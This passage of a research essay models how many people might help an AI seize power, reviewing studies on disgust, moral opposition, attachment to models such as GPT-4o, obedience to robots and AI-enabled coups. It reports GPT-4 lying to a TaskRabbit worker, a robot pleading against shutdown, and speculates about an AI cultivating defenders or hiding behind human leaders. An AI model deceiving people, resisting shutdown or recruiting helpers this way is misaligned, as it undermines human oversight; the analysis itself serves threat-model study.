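Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, tried to separate the first two. They had 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania rate seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog dirt, in two sessions three weeks apart. In one session the students rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other how strongly it made them feel reactions such as nausea or being "creeped out". On a scale from 0 to 6, the events scored 3.83 for disgust but only 2.60 for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite,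 about the same as for feeling creeped out (2.42). So people who call something disgusting may mainly mean that it creeps them out.

Three weeks later, the students said whether they favoured restricting genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research, no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. Students who were easily creeped out were more likely to favour such absolute restrictions, but bodily disgust did not predict support for them once the researchers controlled for the other reactions. Although these are correlations among students at one university, they suggest that absolute opposition to new technologies is related more to fear of the unknown than to bodily disgust.

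Software seems unlikely to nauseate anyone, since it has no smell and nobody has to touch or swallow it. An AI could provoke bodily disgust by what it asked of people, such as requiring its helpers to accept an implant, but a human faction could make revolting demands too.

Eeriness is more likely. The best-known account of it is the "uncanny valley", which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost complete and the small remaining faults become unsettling. His examples included an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold when shaken. Text on a screen has no such faults of appearance, but in 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people were more unnerved by a computer they believed could feel than by one they believed could plan and act. An AI that talked about its emotions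 to win sympathy might therefore repel some of the people it was trying to recruit.

Royzman and colleagues cite a survey that linked creepiness to unpredictable behaviour and to threats that may or may not be real. An AI with unclear aims and growing power would fit that description even without a face or voice. A secretive human conspiracy would fit it too, so eeriness is not entirely specific to machines.

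### What people condemn in AI

Software can provoke moral condemnation. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12, ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and then rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant scored highest (6.01), and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest (1.31).

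The five descriptions together predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average acceptability, whereas risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent. Some of this predictive power may be circular, because people who dislike a use tend to tick the negative descriptions. When the researchers corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who approved and people who disapproved, the five descriptions still predicted 47 per cent.

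The description closest to revulsion is "unnatural". Among uses of AI by organisations, one that everybody called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar one that nobody did. For personal uses the difference was 1.6 points, less than the 2.7 points gained by a use that everybody thought beneficial. But the model behind these estimates always adds benefits and objections together in this way. It predicts average ratings, so it could not reveal a group of people for whom no benefit would be enough.

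On items about an AI's own wishes, participants on average found it barely acceptable for an institution to respect an AI's requests about its working conditions (4.17). They found it more acceptable to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing (5.24), or to delete a companion that asked not to be "killed" (4.75). Many people who are polite to machines apparently see little wrong with overruling them. Someone who thinks this way might find it perverse to put an AI in charge, but not necessarily unforgivable.

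Participants with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, with a modest correlation of 0.22. Those who had experience of a particular use also tended to see it as less unnatural. If experience causes these differences, any eeriness people feel should fade as they work with AI. But people who dislike AI may also avoid it and so never gain the experience.

Some people don't weigh AI's good and bad effects against each other. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) examined the reasons people give for accepting or rejecting uses of AI. The two least acceptable uses were AI as a primary school teacher and AI as a lawyer. The results suggested that people who rejected a use were more inclined to argue from rules. But concern about harm can sound like a rule. One participant who supported an AI lifestyle coach would have turned against it "if it caused harm to even one person".

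### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

Psychologists call opposition consequence-insensitive when a person says they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues investigated how much opposition to AI is of this kind. They first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines reflect how journalists write and don't measure how firmly readers hold their views.

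The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 per cent opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents said that the risks and benefits made no difference, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. If more than half of the opponents of every use were immovable in this way, they would make up at least 3 per cent of the public for the least opposed use and between 22 and 44 per cent for the most opposed. This pattern may not hold for every use, since an earlier version of the paper found it in only three of the four uses studied.

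People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others, and a single factor explained attitudes to all of them better than separate judgements about each. Opponents usually gave practical reasons, but the researchers think these mostly justify a moral reaction people already have. If they are right, the reaction would probably extend to an AI seeking power, though the researchers didn't ask about that.

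Moral opposition also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score went with a 42 per cent drop in AI use, a large effect after so long. But more than half of the use remained, so moral opposition seems to have worked partly as a deterrent that benefits could outweigh, at least among moderate opponents. This average cannot show whether the strongest opponents gave up the benefit entirely, and the benefit was presumably small.

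Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Inzlicht emphasises that people who moralize AI are a minority, despite how loud they are and how much media attention they get.

In 2025 "clanker", a slur for robots in *Star Wars*, spread on social media as an insult for delivery robots and chatbots. US Senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill on AI in customer service. Some of the jokes imitated racist ones, with robots as the despised minority. The word's popularity shows that people readily treat machines as an outgroup in play, but it is weak evidence of real group hostility, because many people who use the word are joking and others are annoyed with a company's customer service. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who say "clanker" are less willing to deal with a machine.

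### The precedent of genetically modified food

The debate about whether such opposition is absolute began with genetically modified (GM) food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked Americans whether they agreed that genetic engineering of plants and animals "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 per cent opposed genetic engineering, and 71 per cent of the opponents agreed with the statement. These absolute opponents reported more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating GM food (5.48 against 4.42 on a nine-point scale).

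*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found the same pattern abroad. In its survey of 1,599 people, 93 per cent of French opponents and 87 per cent of German opponents were insensitive to consequences.

Critics doubt that people mean it when they claim absolute moral opposition. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and reported that among supposed absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. They called the result "empty absolutism", because people give up nothing by agreeing with a hypothetical statement. The original researchers rejected this analysis in a published reply.

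A later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, tested this more directly in five studies. Most of the presumed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, almost no absolutists remained. Most opponents were also willing to welcome GM food once they were helped to imagine a world where it was safe and useful.

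Another result from the 2016 survey supports the critics. Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted it banned whatever the benefits. It is doubtful that so many would still want a ban if such fishing were the only way to end a famine. More likely, they agreed because they could not imagine a benefit that would justify killing dolphins.

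These criticisms probably also apply to the AI surveys, because those surveys measured the same kind of insensitivity. No one seems to have asked the clarified questions about AI. If they reduced the number of immovable opponents as much as they did for GM food, few people would still count as immovable opponents of AI.

That would not make the rest easy to recruit, however. The participants who changed their minds about GM food had imagined that it was harmless. A man who opposes AI because he thinks it will hurt people might likewise drop his objection if he came to believe it wouldn't, but a bribe gives him no reason to believe that. An AI that was taking power by force would also be giving him evidence that it is harmful.

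Moral arguments might weaken people's refusal more than money would. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that opposition to GM food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. A persuasive AI could perhaps convince some people that helping it was right, but they would then be joining from conviction, which falls outside the comparison.

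### Offers that harden refusal

Research on sacred values suggests that offering a reward can even backfire. Scott and colleagues describe such values as unconditional bans on certain actions, which people refuse to trade for money. In experiments published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars to save a boy's life. Participants condemned him if he let the boy die, but they also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he saved him at once. They seem to have felt that a decent person would not even consider the price.

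In surveys published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Each deal required the respondents' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land, and some versions added a large material benefit. The added benefit increased anger and support for violence among people who had said that such a concession could never be acceptable. These people reacted better when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. A 2010 study by Morteza Dehghani, Atran and others found a similar backlash against material incentives among the minority of Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred.

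In the threshold rule, this means that K grows with B. If each unit of reward added half a unit to a person's starting K, larger rewards would still lower his threshold, but never below 50 per cent. If each unit added a full unit, he would never join.

An AI might find it harder than a human faction to overcome this kind of refusal. Settlers and Palestinians softened when their opponents made a painful sacrifice. If people think an AI has no feelings and holds nothing sacred, they may not believe it can sacrifice anything, and its concessions would look calculated.

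Yet people often give up values they have called absolute when they think about counterexamples, or when the harm is small and unlikely, as Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000. Tetlock found that many opponents of a market in human organs softened their opposition if they believed it was the only way to save lives and that the poor would be protected. He distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against money or convenience, from tragic ones, which set two sacred values against each other. People resent taboo trade-offs, but they do make tragic ones, even though they agonise over them.

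In a struggle for power, the reward would often be the safety of a person's family. Someone who would refuse cash from an AI might accept protection for his children and tell himself it was his duty as a parent. Officials who served occupying armies often said they had stayed to limit the damage. The surveys and laboratory tasks on AI didn't offer people rewards of this kind, so they are a poor test of whether moral refusal would withstand such rewards.

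### Who would be out of reach

Bodily disgust probably adds almost nothing to K when the AI is only software. Eeriness may add a little for many people, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow with the stakes, so its effect on the threshold would shrink as they rose.

Moral condemnation is more likely to remove some people from the pool of potential supporters. In the surveys of AI uses, fewer than 44 per cent of people were immovable opponents of even the most unpopular use, and a clearer question would probably reduce that share a great deal. But helping an AI seize power is far more serious than using one to make a picture. If a survey asked about it, most people would probably say they would refuse at any odds, as most did over the dolphins, but their answers would be a poor guide to how many would still refuse under pressure.

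Someone who would never help anybody seize power by force would refuse both an AI and a human faction, so his refusal does not show whether being nonhuman matters. The relevant people are those who could accept a human usurper but not a machine. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured a related conviction by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. But its questions did not vary how well the machines performed or how many civilians they harmed, so answering "no" does not show that a person would keep that view whatever the consequences. A reasonable guess is that only a small minority would refuse an AI, and only an AI, whatever the reward, though nobody has measured it.

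Even a small group of refusers could raise the threshold K for people who had no strong moral objection of their own. If the refusers were as loud as Inzlicht says, others might overestimate how many people agreed with them, and Makovi and colleagues' games suggest that people look to each other for guidance on how to treat machines.

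## Weigh the cases in which people took a machine's side

Some people, unlike the refusers, may find it easier to join an AI than a human faction. In the threshold rule, such a person has a negative K because he values being on the AI's side whoever wins. If B and C are both 10 and K is −4, his threshold is 0.3. If K is −10, his threshold is zero, and he would help an AI even if he expected it to lose.

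The rule also gives a possible way to recognise such people. Someone who takes a risk for a machine's sake, and expects no reward if it gets its way, must have a negative K, since nothing else in the rule would lead him to act. Few real cases are that clear, because people have also sided with machines out of belief in a cause, on instructions from someone in authority, or for money.

A half-joking essay on an online forum divides the humans who might help a rogue AI into "rationalists", who agree with its goals, and "believers", who care about the AI itself and would support whatever it wanted. Its author expected believers to be more dangerous but could not estimate how many there would be. The distinction is still useful because the evidence for the two groups is very different.

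### Attachment

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that he believed a language model called LaMDA was a person. He had been testing it for offensive speech and published edited conversations in which it described a fear of being switched off. He also said he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google replied that the evidence did not support his claims. It put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

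Lemoine had little to gain from taking LaMDA's side and lost his job over it, so his K was probably negative. But he was opposing his employer, and he described LaMDA to colleagues as a sweet kid who wanted to help the world, so he had no reason to think he was betraying other people. Nobody would have been hurt if he had got his way.

Far more people took the side of GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers use it again. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

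In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. Some users had named the model and thought no other model could replace it. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments from Japan, including one from a user who had cried all morning.

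Many protesters were also angry at having no say. In Lai's sample, 28 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. About half of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed used such language. Lai cautions that the posts came from only 381 accounts, and that people may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

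The larger analysis, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family. Wu collected only posts with the campaign's own hashtag, so the figures describe committed supporters.

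Wu's analysis may not be fully independent of the campaign. In a May 2026 document, three months before the paper appeared, the #Keep4o Community (2026) cited exactly 61,846 analysed posts to support its case. It also claimed more than a million posts in total and 1,300 personal testimonies, figures that nobody outside the campaign seems to have checked.

The campaigners asked only that OpenAI restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to it as an extra. An earlier press release from the #keep4o community (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust", much as customers of any firm might. The campaigners stood to get back something they enjoyed, so B was above zero, and most of them lost nothing by posting. A negative K therefore isn't needed to explain their behaviour. They were also joining thousands of other people in a dispute with a company, which probably made it easier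 to feel loyal to both humans and the model.

Restoring the model could have harmed other people. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, blaming his conversations with GPT-4o. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered users too much. Supporters could answer that the model had helped them through depression, as some people in Lai's sample said. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. GPT-4o seems to have had this effect without anyone intending it, but an AI that wanted defenders could try to produce it on purpose.

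### Pity for a machine

The GPT-4o campaigners had used the model for months, but two experiments suggest that some people will take a machine's side after only a few minutes, at least when they lose nothing by doing so.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Of those, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

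Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been given a choice. So fewer than 30 per cent acted out of concern for the robot. The robot's earlier manner, chatty or businesslike, made no significant difference to how many people left it on. Participants who already disliked robots hesitated about as long whether or not the robot pleaded, which suggests that pleas mostly affect people who already like machines.

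People can also sympathise with a robot and still harm it under slight pressure. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an experimenter told participants to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants were uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them continued to the highest voltage. In a comparable version of the original experiment, which had a human victim, 40 per cent did.

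In the other experiment, people came closer to taking sides against a person. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes research in which 244 people played an on-screen ball game with another human and an AI player. In some games, the other human never threw the ball to the AI. Participants mostly responded by throwing the ball to the AI more often, as people do in similar experiments when the excluded player is human.

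In this game, one player treated another unfairly, and people seem to have applied their ordinary sense of fairness to the machine. An AI could exploit this by presenting itself as the victim of its owners. The human lost only some throws, though, and the researchers caution that a virtual ball game may not reflect how people deal with AI in conversation. Neither experiment tested whether participants would accept a loss themselves or cause someone else a serious one.

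### Conviction

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build machines far more intelligent than humans would come to dominate world politics. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called supporters of building them "Cosmists" and opponents "Terrans". He expected Cosmists to see creating godlike machines as humanity's purpose, and Terrans to be willing to kill Cosmists to prevent it. He thought the resulting war could kill billions of people.

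De Garis based this forecast on his own reasoning about how people would react and on his conflict between wanting to build such machines and fearing the result. So far the dispute has not become violent on anything like that scale. It also divides people less neatly than he expected, since many who want very capable AI also want it to stay under human control.

A few people hold views close to Cosmism. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Others have compared advanced AI to humanity's children, who may rightly take over from their parents. People who hold these views have suffered little for them, and some are respected in their field.

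There seems to be no reliable figure for how many people want AI to rule. The poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control suggests a loose upper limit of about one in five. The true share is probably far smaller, because the remaining fifth must include many people who were indifferent or distrusted the government.

Someone could also agree that AI should eventually succeed humanity without joining a particular AI that is seizing power. Sutton imagines a mostly peaceful transition, and a person who shares his hopes might consider a violent AI an unworthy successor. Anyone who did support such an AI would be acting from conviction and so falls outside the comparison. These supporters could still matter a great deal, because they might help the AI even when it seemed unlikely to win.

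### Obedience

People have also harmed others because a machine told them to. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) analysed 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

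In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder version of Milgram's experiment with either a professor or a humanoid robot giving the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the researchers limited the experiment to ten buttons, or 150 volts, for ethical reasons. In each group of 20, 18 people pressed all ten. Those who refused did so at the seventh button or later.

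In the other experiments, participants did dull work and hurt nobody. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) describes one at the University of Manitoba in which people renamed computer files for up to 80 minutes. They could leave at any time, but whenever they tried to, an experimenter pressed them to continue. The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Many participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and some suspected it was broken but carried on.

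| Experiment | Task | Machine in charge | Human in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving supposed shocks, up to 150 volts | 90% obeyed to the end | 90% obeyed to the end |
| World Economic Forum | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 46% obeyed to the end | 86% obeyed to the end |
| Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* | Tedious work | 63% obeyed | 75% obeyed |

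The equal rates in the shock experiment are weak evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Almost everyone obeyed at these low voltages, which also left little room for a difference to appear. Maj and colleagues found a smaller gap than the Manitoba researchers did, although people worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot.

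*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* measured how long people kept practising a task after they first asked to stop. Participants practised finding targets in radar images, and a coach called Alex urged them to continue each time they tried to move on to the test. They continued for about 21 minutes with a human coach and about 10 with a robot. It made no difference whether the robot was humanoid or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. All the groups had practised for about the same time before the coach intervened, so the gap comes from how they responded to the coach rather than how much they liked the task.

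Researchers disagree about what gives a robot authority. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found no effect of a robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggest that its perceived status may matter more. But *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews conflicting studies, one in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

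In all of these experiments, a university had put the robot in charge. Participants may have assumed that the researchers had approved the robot's orders, in which case they were obeying the university. Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that affected how many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments, including the experimenter's legitimacy and pressure from others to disobey. An AI trying to overthrow a government would lack the legitimacy that the university gave the robot, and many people would be urging its helpers to stop. An AI that gave orders through an existing army or office might still have that institution's legitimacy.

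Obedience also doesn't require guessing who will win. The participants who pressed all ten buttons expected no reward from the robot and could not have lost anything by backing the wrong side. But if K for obeying a robot had been very high, many more participants would presumably have refused. So the shock experiment is some evidence that taking orders from a machine is not repellent in itself, even when the orders are to hurt someone.

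*When Humans Obey AI* reports six studies with 972 people. In the last one, a chatbot acting as the experimenter told participants to cheat in a dice game, and those who had scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more. The published summary mentions no human experimenter for comparison, so people might have cheated just as much if a person had told them to.

The questionnaire results suggest that some people defer to AI because they tend to submit to authority, and others because they like to dominate and exploit people. High scorers also tended to have more of the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Of the people in these cases, the one who uses an AI's orders as an excuse to cheat most resembles an opportunist. But he cheats for immediate gain in a small game, and it is unknown whether he would also support an AI in a struggle for power.

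### Pay and votes

In 2026 some people worked directly for AI agents through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February and lets agents hire people for jobs that must be done in person, such as collecting a parcel or going to a meeting. Signing up is weak evidence of siding with a machine, because the jobs are mostly harmless and a worker can assume that some person owns the agent and pays the bill. Most of these workers are probably serving a human customer who uses the agent as an intermediary.

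In an earlier case, when researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. He didn't know he was helping a machine, so we can't infer his K from his help.

Even workers who know they are working for an AI do not need to consider its chances of gaining power. They are paid when the job is done, so p hardly matters to them. Their willingness suggests that K is at most a few dollars for small, legal jobs. Someone who helped an AI take over would usually not get most of the reward until the AI had won, and would risk prison in the meantime.

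Voting is closer to choosing a ruler. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide the city's policies. He came third, with about 4,000 votes, or 9 per cent. In 2024 Victor Miller told voters in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that a chatbot called VIC would make his decisions as mayor, and won about 3 per cent of the vote. The same year Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament as "AI Steve" and came last in his constituency, with 179 votes.

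A secret ballot removes the fear of what neighbours will think, so these results might reveal support that people would hide elsewhere. But in each case a human would have held the office and answered to the law. Some supporters probably voted as a joke or a protest, as people do for other fringe candidates. None of the three had a serious chance of winning, so their voters were not trying to join the winning side.

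### Devoted helpers and opportunists

Far fewer people seem to take a machine's side when they have more to lose. When participants in Horstmann's study had nothing at stake, 30 per cent left on a robot that pleaded not to be switched off. Shortly before GPT-4o was retired, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, some of them for practical reasons. The #keep4o posts in Wu's sample came from a few thousand accounts. Lemoine lost his job after taking LaMDA's side, and nobody else at Google is known to have done so.

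These groups are too different to form a curve. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among people who had the choice was higher than 0.1 per cent. Some people who were fond of it had probably moved on. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people. If one in a hundred of those would take a serious risk for a model, that would be thousands of people, though the one-in-a-hundred figure is invented. That would be far too few to make an army, but some of them might work in places where their help would matter.

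These cases suggest that K for some AIs is negative in a small minority of people, and that this minority could grow as people spend more time with AI companions. It is unclear how negative K is for them. Apart from participants in laboratory shock experiments, who were following instructions, hardly anyone in these cases knowingly harmed another person for a machine. Lemoine's devotion might not have lasted if LaMDA had threatened his family. People were also attached to one particular model, so someone who loved GPT-4o could be as hostile as anyone else to a different AI trying to seize power.

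The cases are much weaker evidence about opportunists, who would have no affection for the AI and would join because they expected it to win, like the supporters of the Shah who went over to Khomeini. They would probably make up most of the AI's helpers if it came close to victory. No AI has yet been a plausible winner of a struggle for power, so nobody has had the chance to join one for that reason. Opportunists could therefore easily have a K well above zero and still not appear in these cases.

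## Allow for human intermediaries and doubted promises

An opportunist might join an AI without realizing it. An AI seeking power could act openly, work through a human leader, or leave people unsure whether it was involved. Someone who thought he was joining an ordinary human faction would feel no disloyalty to humanity, so his K would be whatever he felt about that faction.

He would also want to know whether the winner would reward him. The threshold rule so far assumes that a winning side always delivers B. Anyone who doubted this would need better odds of winning before joining, even if he did not mind siding with a machine.

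### Suspecting an AI and knowing about it

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people treat a partner who may have let ChatGPT decide for them. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games for money, including the Trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which two players earn most if both cooperate but a player who cooperates alone earns least. ChatGPT made some of the decisions, and the person it replaced kept the winnings. Some participants gave separate answers for a human decision-maker and for ChatGPT, while others gave a single answer without knowing which they faced.

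Participants treated ChatGPT worse than humans in all five games. In the Trust game, 62 per cent trusted it with their money, while 74 per cent trusted a human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49 per cent cooperated with it and 56 per cent with a human. But participants who did not know who was deciding behaved as they would have with a human, even though on average they thought it likely that others would hand their decisions to ChatGPT. In this condition, 41 per cent of decisions did go to it.

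If people gave a political movement the same benefit of the doubt, it would lose little support over rumours that an AI was behind it, and only clear evidence would raise their thresholds. But people would have more reason to investigate a movement than a partner in a game, and the movement's opponents would publicise whatever they found. In a further test, 647 people tried to identify ChatGPT's decisions. In most games they did no better than chance when they saw only the decisions, but they usually beat chance when they could also read the short reasons given for them. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical. The test used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may be harder to detect.

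The experiment also suggests that a human leader would lose some support if people knew an AI was making his decisions. Participants trusted ChatGPT less even though it was acting for a real person who kept the money. Telling them that the AI's choices reflected that person's own preferences did not help.

*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), an account of the study for general readers, attributes the result to participants expecting the machine to be selfish and playing defensively. ChatGPT in fact always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but it often gave little back in the Trust game, so people who kept their money were partly right.

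These results differ from those of Karpus and colleagues, whose openers trusted an AI at least as often as they trusted a human. The AI in that study came with a reassuring description, and each participant met only one kind of partner. Many of Dvorak's participants had to answer for a human and ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. All of the games were played only once, so nobody could learn from experience.

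### Who receives the machine's winnings

A machine can also seem more human if people know that a person benefits from what it earns. But in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 experiments with machine players and found that in 132 of them, researchers told participants nothing about where the machine's money went.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played the dictator game, in which one player chooses how to divide money with another. The rest played a version in which the partner first decided whether to let them choose. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between a division that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. The table shows how often they chose the less selfish division.

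| Partner, and who received its money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human | 30% |
| A machine, with the money going to another participant | 24% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14% |
| A machine that kept the money | 13% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9% |

Participants treated a machine that kept its earnings differently from a human, but the difference shrank by more than half when the machine earned money for a person. Whether that person had done anything to deserve the money made no clear difference. Participants also returned favours to machines that earned for a person, but not to other machines.

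Participants who had no information tended to believe whatever suited them. About 42 per cent said that nobody received the money, which would make it harmless to take. Among 150 people who read the same instructions without playing, only 18 per cent thought so. Someone tempted by an AI's offer might instead persuade himself that a respectable person must be in charge of the AI, because that would make the offer easier to accept.

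A 2026 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma at Universitat Jaume I in Spain found that it did not matter whether a human received the machine's winnings. The conflict with the dictator game results probably comes from differences between the games. A dictator gives up money and gets nothing in return, so he cares a great deal who benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people also cooperate because they expect their partner to cooperate, and when they play repeatedly, they can gain by keeping the cooperation going. These motives don't depend on where the partner's money ends up.

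A recruit expects something back, so his decision is more like a Prisoner's Dilemma than a gift. A human beneficiary might therefore do less to attract opportunists than the dictator game suggests. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 126 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, and could chat with it. They cooperated at a high rate, which also suggests that people can deal with a machine for their own advantage without much thought about who is behind it.

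### Coalitions of people and AI

In a real struggle for power, people and AI systems might be on the same side, and outsiders might not be able to tell which was in control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize a state. It mainly covers human leaders whose AI systems obey them, but it also describes a case in which the leaders wrongly believe the systems are loyal. The coup might succeed at first, and the AI might then take power from the leaders.

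Someone who joined such a coup would have been deciding whether to follow a human leader. The K for a human faction would have applied to him even though he ended up serving an AI, and his reluctance to side with a machine would not have affected his decision. Estimates of how many people would knowingly join an AI are therefore a poor guide to how much human help an AI could get in this way. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to use an AI for a coup if it obviously has aims of its own, so a mixed coalition would probably not advertise the AI's independence.

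A recruit who did suspect the AI might still join, but he would have to consider whether the leader would stay in charge long enough to pay him. Suppose he thinks the leader has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of the AI, and that a leader who keeps control has a 70 per cent chance of keeping his word. If the recruit expects nothing from the AI itself, he would put his chance of being paid after a victory at 56 per cent.

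Even if a coalition were open about the AI's role, its human members might reduce K for later recruits, who would have comrades and could tell themselves that they were following people. Human members might also make the AI's promises easier to believe, since a leader who had known his followers for years would have more to lose by deceiving them. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would accept a human's guarantee of an AI's promises.

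### Adding doubt to the threshold

Let q be the chance, as the person sees it, that the side would pay him if it won. Victory is then worth qB to him on average, and he joins when

p > (C + K) / (qB + C).

With B and C at 10 and K at 2, his threshold is 0.6 if he is sure of payment. If he thinks payment is as likely as not (q = 0.5), it rises to 0.8. Someone who trusted the AI completely but had a K of 6 would also have a threshold of 0.8. So if all we know is that people want better odds before they join an AI, we can't tell whether they are loyal to humans or doubt that the AI would pay.

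The two differ in what happens as the stakes rise, as long as K stays constant.

| | B = C = 10 | B = C = 40 | B = C = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low identity cost, full trust (K = 2, q = 1) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
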